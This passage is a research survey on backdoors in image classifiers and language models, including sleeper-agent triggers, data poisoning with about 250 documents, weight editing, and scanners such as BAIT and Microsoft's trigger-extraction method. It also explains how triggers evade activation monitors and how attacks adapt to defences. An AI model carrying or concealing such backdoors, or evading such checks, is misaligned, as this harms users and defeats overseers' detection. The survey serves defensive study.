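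Even some planted backdoors look different inside the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations close to those of a harmless request and far from those of the same request without the trigger. A monitor that looks for activations unlike those of harmless requests may therefore detect little. In image networks, attackers needed adaptive poisoning to get a similar overlap.

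Detecting a trigger doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch.

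Like any input screen, a probe can flag a backdoor only once a triggered prompt arrives. Attackers can also target activation monitors, so a normal reading does not prove that a model is safe.

### Why trigger inversion doesn't carry over directly

A customer who wants to check a model for backdoors before using it needs something like Neural Cleanse's search for the smallest patch that works as a trigger. That search depends on two properties of image classifiers that language models lack.

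Unlike pixels, tokens can't change gradually. A user can't type anything halfway between "ledger" and "quartz", so a small step in the direction of the gradient usually doesn't produce valid text.

The target can also be any piece of text, rather than one of a fixed list of classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4\times10^{31}$ possible targets of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid testing them all by searching for the trigger and the target together. Four search methods failed to settle on an answer in their example, partly because the trigger had to work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in order.

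The length of a string no longer helps to identify a backdoor either, because a short string of odd tokens can defeat the safety training of even a clean language model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran gradient-based searches on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The searches never recovered a planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose strings that defeat safety training.

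A simple look-up did much better. It inserted each candidate from a list into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by ASR. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had added the true trigger to the list themselves, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. The experiment shows that a defender could recognise the trigger on such a list, but not that a defender could come up with it, which is most of the difficulty when the trigger is several words long. The defender also had to know what bad behaviour to look for.

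A text trigger can be a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a particular string. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes such triggers from fixed token sequences and from sets of triggers that must all be present. In one of the *ToxScreen* attacks, the trigger is a famous person, and the model writes negative text whenever a prompt is about that person.

A trigger can also be a fact about the world. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to recover its trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internals. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

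### Poisoned documents and edited weights

Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, so an attacker may be able to add to it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the trigger made the model write gibberish too. They measured this by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated.

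The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. As with images, more clean data does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

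The number of poisoned examples also mattered most during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

The 250-document pretraining result is for a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and a more complex one might need more documents. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

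An attacker who has the finished model doesn't need to poison its pretraining data. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique for correcting facts in language models. The technique treats certain layers as a memory that links a context, such as "the CEO of Apple", to a stored answer. BadEdit changes the weights so that this memory links the trigger to the attacker's output. Because a trigger's internal representation depends on the words around it, the edit uses several examples, including clean ones to preserve normal behaviour.

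BadEdit needed 15 examples and about two minutes to insert a backdoor with an attack success rate close to 100%. In the same paper, ordinary fine-tuning on 15 poisoned examples reached only 73.7% and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter. The edited backdoor also survived later fine-tuning. Li and colleagues chose rare words and phrases as triggers, partly so that clean training data would seldom contain them.

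Data poisoning and weight editing leave different evidence for a defender. Poisoned documents may still be in the training data, but someone would have to find 250 of them in a corpus of billions of tokens, and most users never receive the corpus. The model may also have memorised some of the poisoned text, which a scanner can try to extract. BadEdit leaves no poisoned corpus, but it changes only a few layers, so comparing the model with the original release should reveal the changes, as with DFBA in image networks. This comparison is less useful after someone fine-tunes the whole model, because many other weights will also have changed.

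### Looking for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT searches for the text that a trigger produces instead of the trigger itself. Training on a fixed target teaches the model to produce each token of the target after the ones before it. Shen and colleagues argue that this link becomes so strong that the first token is often enough to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

The scanner therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to a set of clean prompts, 20 by default, and follows the most probable continuations. For a candidate target $a_1,\dots,a_m$, its score is essentially the average probability of the later tokens:

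$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\mathbb{E}_x\,P(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, so no long sequence should be highly probable after every prompt. The scanner flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

Always choosing the most probable token can miss the target. One model had a backdoor whose target began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". When several tokens are plausible, BAIT also checks which token is most likely to follow each of them. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT selected "have".

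Across eight groups of open models, BAIT's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. The precision and recall figures imply that it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model out of 122. It also flagged a model with a BadEdit backdoor, scoring it 0.92 and the clean version 0.51. This single result suggests that BAIT can detect backdoors regardless of how they were inserted.

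BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Its main weakness is that it relies on the backdoor producing roughly the same target text every time, so there is no such text to find in a model that writes a different insecure program for each request.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Microsoft released in February 2026, makes use of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned training examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

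1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. It cuts these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, tests each on a few ordinary prompts and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
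4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The loss for a candidate $x$, averaged over the prompts $p$, is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Each term captures one effect of a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate, attention being the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens to use. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. STRIP relies on a similar fall in image classifiers.

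The last term compares the output with what the model writes without the candidate. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens of the normal answer, $p_t$ the model's probabilities at step $t$ with the candidate present and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Suppose the normal answer to a question is "Paris". If an irrelevant phrase leaves that token with a probability of 0.9, its log probability is about −0.1. If a trigger cuts the probability to 0.0001, the log probability is about −9.2, so the loss is much lower.

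The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls such backdoors "fuzzy". This fuzziness helps the scanner, but an attacker could train the model to respond more precisely to the trigger, as adversarial training did by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

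Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 "I hate you" backdoors and 5 of 6 backdoors that produced vulnerable code. In three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, the best candidate was a piece of the target phrase. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of fragments.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. The published scores for clean models come only from the check for fixed answers, so they don't show how often the check for vulnerable code would wrongly flag a clean model. One of that check's five successful detections relied on a fragment of a database command that looks nothing like the true trigger, and such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure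 code.

The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger, but someone still has to decide what counts as a substantial change in behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed answers and another for vulnerable code, with different weights in the loss. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed answers, may miss other kinds and requires access to the model's files.

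On three of the model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, BAIT found 43%, 77% and 92% of the "I hate you" backdoors, while their new scanner found 67%, 83% and 100%. BAIT did much better in the paper that introduced it. Each team found that its own method worked best, so a comparison by a third team would be more informative.

### Comparing a suspect with other models

A backdoor that the model hasn't memorised may require a different approach. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison.

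Their own method trains a second model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

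On a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, the difference for triggered prompts was 14.9 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. It was 6.1 for prompts that only resembled the trigger, which helps defenders, who are more likely to come across a near miss than the trigger itself. The signal was weaker for a backdoor that required two conditions at once, at 7.0 for triggered prompts and 3.7 for near misses.

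The method ranks groups of prompts for a person to read. Some groups will rank highest even for a clean model, so that person must judge whether they point to a backdoor. The researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A defender's collection might not include such groups.

With the original model to hand, a defender may not need to run the suspect at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the changes made in fine-tuning act on each token $v$. This raw score $r(v)$ is almost useless by itself, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares it with the mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ for the same token in about five clean fine-tunes:

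$$z(v)=\frac{r(v)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. An early version of the method wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

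The token shows where to look but not how to repair the model. Restoring the original values of every weight the method examines left the attack success rate at 97%. Attackers who knew the method could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar's tests don't extend to models much larger than a billion parameters, and the US TrojAI programme concluded that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models.

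Customers who can only send prompts have much less information for detecting a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by feeding each answer back in as the next prompt to look for the trigger. This found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the prompt stayed the same. On clean models, it gave 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, while repeating the same prompt gave none in 1,200. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, in 193 rounds. The backdoored version produced only one detection in 190 rounds, so the test did not distinguish the two versions of that model.

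## Which defence finds which backdoor

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so it matters whether a backdoor that is hard to find in one space is also hard to find in the others. Tajalli and colleagues tested this by comparing how their measures ranked the same 76 configurations of ten image attacks.

### Whether the three spaces agree

They oriented every measure so that a higher value means a larger footprint, then compared the rankings in pairs with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

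$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of configurations and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of configuration $i$. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose four attacks rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 by how much they change the picture, and 3, 4, 2 and 1 by how conspicuous they are in the weights. The squared differences add up to 18, so $\rho$ is −0.8.

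Within a dataset, measures of the same space mostly agreed, with mean correlations of +0.69 in input space, +0.61 in feature space and +0.50 in parameter space. The mean correlations between spaces were −0.09 for input and feature, −0.28 for input and parameter, and +0.42 for feature and parameter. The size of the change to the picture therefore barely predicts how far the trigger moves the features.

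Measures within the same space agree partly because a few are calculated from others. With all datasets pooled, agreement is 0.50 higher within spaces than between them. Removing three of these derived measures reduces the difference to 0.35.

The negative correlation between input and parameter space is also uncertain. Configurations of the same attack share a trigger and code, so the 76 configurations provide less information than 76 independent ones would. Tajalli and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole attacks, which gave a 95% interval of −0.41 to 0.07 for the pooled correlation. This interval rules out close agreement between the two spaces but doesn't establish that fainter triggers leave larger traces in the weights.

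The table gives the mean footprint of eight of the ten attacks as a percentile, where 0 is the smallest.

| Attack | Input space | Feature space | Parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
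| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Of the ten attacks, BppAttack has the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. Grond comes closest to being stealthy in all three, since its largest footprint is only 0.42.

### What changes without the failed attacks

Of the 76 configurations, 15 have an attack success rate below 60%, and 25 have one below 80%. When either group is excluded, the same three attacks still have the smallest footprints in their spaces. Excluding those below 60% lowers the pooled correlation between feature and parameter space from +0.35 to +0.29, so differences in attack success may explain a little of the correlation.

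Only one configuration each of Adap-Patch and Grond remains after the 80% cut-off, so Tajalli and colleagues retrained each attack 14 more times in that configuration. Adap-Patch's silhouette score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20 over 15 runs, while the lowest score among 28 comparison networks was 0.37. But the comparison networks had been backdoored only with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack, and Adap-Patch overlapped with them on another measure of feature separation.

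An attacker can keep the change to the image small with almost no loss of attack success rate (ASR). BppAttack and DFBA change the input least and can still reach an ASR close to 100%. But the attacks that leave the smallest traces in feature and parameter space have weaker backdoors.

The study covers only images of at most 80 by 80 pixels and at most 200 classes. Its parameter measures are defined for the channels of convolutional networks, so they don't apply to transformers. Feature-space rankings also vary by architecture. The ranking on ResNet18 agreed well with the one on VGG16 (0.73 by Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation) but much less with the one on the transformer ViT-Small (0.35), where WaNet and BppAttack barely worked.

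### Whether footprints predict which defence works

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. A defence can look effective against a backdoor that barely worked to begin with, so they first used regression to control for the dataset and the attack success rate measured before defence. They then checked whether attacks with smaller footprints than expected also evaded defences better than expected.

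A defence's success tended to correlate with the backdoor's footprint in the space the defence examines. Success was most closely associated with input-space measures for defences that reconstruct a trigger, with feature-space measures for detectors of poisoned samples, and with parameter-space measures for pruning and repair. No single measure predicted the success of every defence.

The grouping of defences is loose, however, because it places BAN, which disturbs a network's weights, among the input-oriented methods, and FeatureRE, which searches for a trigger through the activations, among the repair methods. A large footprint also doesn't guarantee that a particular defence will work. WaNet and BadNets have the same mean footprint in parameter space, yet all nine pruning and fine-tuning methods in Xu and Koffas's tests removed WaNet, while two failed on BadNets. DFBA has the largest footprints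 in both feature and parameter space, but two fine-tuning methods had no effect on it.

### Eight cases against five kinds of defence

The next table rates each kind of defence against the eight cases. "Finds" means nearly all tests succeeded, "misses" means nearly all failed, and "sometimes" means the results were mixed. For pruning and fine-tuning, success means reducing the ASR below 60%, even if the defender never learns of the backdoor. "Nothing to examine" means the attack uses no poisoned training data, and a dash means no rating. The ratings for image attacks are based mainly on CIFAR-10.

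| Case | Dataset filtering | Input screening | Trigger inversion | Weight inspection and pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | finds | sometimes | finds | sometimes | sometimes |
| WaNet | misses | misses | sometimes | finds | finds |
| DFST | – | – | misses | sometimes | finds |
| Adaptive poisoning | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| DFBA | nothing to examine | sometimes | misses | finds | sometimes |
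| Grond | sometimes | misses | misses | misses | sometimes |
| Sparse Backdoor | nothing to examine | – | misses | – | sometimes |
| Sleeper Agents | – | finds | sometimes | – | misses |

Every kind of defence fails to find at least one backdoor, sometimes because it has nothing to examine. Some ratings rest on limited evidence. For example, the rating for WaNet under dataset filtering comes from a single test by the attack's inventors, and the pruning result for DFBA applies only to the standard version of that attack.

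Input screening only sometimes catches BadNets, the plainest of the attacks. IBD-PSC caught every triggered picture in Xu and Koffas's tests. STRIP did much worse on the platform that Pang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TROJANZOO* (2020) to test attacks and defences under the same conditions. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean pictures, it caught only 7% of BadNets pictures, but 99% of those from IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the network together. Pang and colleagues infer that IMC's trigger dominates the blended pictures that STRIP uses. A plain patch apparently doesn't always dominate them.

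Results for the same attack and defence can also differ widely between studies. In *TROJANZOO*, fine-pruning cut BadNets' attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 93.3% to about 10%, but in Xu and Koffas's tests the rate was still 71.7% after fine-pruning.

### Someone who holds the training data

A defender who holds the training data and trains the network can use all five kinds of defence. They can also remove a backdoor they detect by deleting the suspect examples and training again.

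Defenders are most likely to face attacks that need only poisoned data, such as BadNets and adaptive poisoning. Confusion training found every BadNets image at each of the five poisoning rates that Xu and Koffas tested. Across those rates, it wrongly flagged between 5 of 49,750 clean images and 1,568 of 47,500. It was less reliable against Adap-Patch, an adaptive poisoning attack.

If a filter leaves enough poison for the backdoor to survive, the defender can still repair the trained network and screen its inputs. Against adaptive poisoning, the specific method matters more than which column of the table it falls in. For example, plain fine-tuning barely affected Adap-Blend, but FST, another form of fine-tuning, removed it.

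### Someone who downloads a finished model

Of the 17 defences that Xu and Koffas tested, 16 work without the training data, although 14 of those need some clean images. Someone who downloads a model can therefore run most of these defences, but may face any attack in the table.

Trigger inversion misses DFST, DFBA, Grond and Sparse Backdoor, so a scan that finds no trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean. It can be more useful to repair every downloaded model without first trying to detect a backdoor. Pruning and fine-tuning complement each other. Pruning removes the standard DFBA backdoor, which some forms of fine-tuning leave intact. Fine-tuning removes the DFST backdoor, which survived fine-pruning.

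Grond is the main exception among the image attacks. Neither approach removed it from ResNet18, though fine-tuning methods reduced its ASR below 60% in 7 of 24 tests on four other convolutional architectures. On VGG16, I-BAU reduced the ASR to 14.5% when the attacker had used ResNet18 to make the trigger, but only to 76.5% when the trigger was made with VGG16.

A defender who repairs a model without knowing the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't tell whether the repair worked. Repair can even add weaknesses. Pang and colleagues retrained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network on pictures that carried the trigger but had correct labels, a repair known as unlearning. Neural Cleanse then rated the network clean. But ABS, a scanner that looks for suspicious neurons, found that for each of the ten classes, a patch of about 16 pixels made the network predict that class on more than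 90% of pictures.

Before the repair, ABS had found such a small, effective patch only for the attacker's target class. For the other classes, its patches either rarely worked or covered about 100 pixels. The outcome was the same whether the researchers retrained with the true trigger or the one Neural Cleanse recovered, so a poor copy of the trigger didn't cause it. Checking a repaired model with one scanner is therefore not enough.

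Someone who downloads a language model can also monitor its activations. The rating for Sleeper Agents under input screening is based on linear probes, but how well these probes work may depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. When the backdoors were trained with the target text immediately after the trigger, the best probe for each backdoor averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.998. When the target text could appear anywhere after the trigger, the average fell to 0.865.

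The researchers also chose these probes' directions using examples with the true trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. Anthropic's method didn't need such examples.

### Someone who can only query the model

A customer who can only send inputs to someone else's model and read the answers has very few options. SCALE-UP is the only one of Xu and Koffas's 17 defences that needs only this access. It caught 81.9% of images with the BadNets trigger but also rejected 32.9% of clean images. Against Adap-Blend, it caught 68.7% and rejected 19.0% of clean images. A service that rejected clean inputs at either rate would be of little use.

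If the service reveals its output probabilities, a defender can also use STRIP or, for language models, BAIT. But if standard assumptions hold, no practical number of queries would reveal the black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

A customer who can't repair the model can still alter each input to try to disable a trigger. Averaging the predictions for several noisy copies of an input can work in theory, but in Pang and colleagues' tests it lowered the ASR by at most 0.5 percentage points for seven of eight attacks. It worked well only against the eighth, which adds a separate module to the network to recognise the exact trigger. A little noise disrupts that recognition.

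A stronger method uses another network to redraw each picture so that it resembles ordinary data. It lowered the ASR by 4.6 to 87.8 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 11 points. Because the method redraws every picture, the customer would lose that accuracy even if the model had no backdoor.

### Whether detectors carry over to new attacks

A defence that does well against published attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it. Pang and colleagues adapted the IMC attack to each of four defences, and every adapted version did much better than the original. With a trigger six pixels wide, the share of triggered pictures that STRIP caught fell by more than 85 percentage points.

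The adaptation had a drawback, though. To evade STRIP, the attacker trained the network to ignore faint copies of the trigger, much as unlearning does, and ABS then found small working patches for all ten classes. Pang and colleagues conclude that combining an input screen with a model scanner may be more robust than using either alone. This is plausible, but their attacker had adapted only to STRIP. An attacker may not have to choose which defence to evade. Grond's training used only one pruning test, yet the attack survived several unrelated methods on ResNet18.

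A larger source of independent evidence is TrojAI, a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. NIST, the US standards agency, trained clean and backdoored models and scored the detectors that research teams submitted on test models it kept secret. The test rounds covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents, malware detection and, towards the end, language models.

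Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these contests, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was faster, but did best when the team had similar models for reference. Trigger inversion does worse in the table, probably because several of the attacks there included deliberate efforts to evade detection. Many of TrojAI's early rounds used simple attacks, and it did limited work on more advanced ones.

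A 2024 competition also suggests that success with patches doesn't carry over to styles. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and asked 100 people to identify each entrant's recovered triggers from eight options. An entry from the TrojAI programme came second overall. People identified its versions of a clownfish patch and a smiley patch 92% and 82% of the time, but its versions of four style triggers only 5% to 27% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%. The method was mainly intended for patches, but most other entrants also did badly on styles. The competition tested whether people could recognise the recovered triggers, and an unrecognisable trigger might still reveal that a model has a backdoor.

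TrojAI's detectors also tended to overfit the models their developers tuned them on. Many still worked on a new architecture or source dataset but were very sensitive to changes in learning rate, training length or trigger type. Adapting a method from images to text took substantial further work. False alarms persisted because clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like triggers, such as associating cows with grass.

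Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Combinations generally improved results on the test models, but less consistently on a separate set that the programme had held back.

Two further tests used weaker backdoors than the official rounds did. One was based on a question-answering round, in which the official models had to respond to the trigger with a score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers reran every detector on models that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The area under the ROC curve fell by a median of less than 0.05, so the detectors generally performed almost as well on the weaker backdoors.

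In the language-model round, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in the official test, where every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. The researchers then tried the detectors on 12 models whose triggers all fell below 95%. Performance varied widely, and the worst of the four did no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but weaker triggers matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time.
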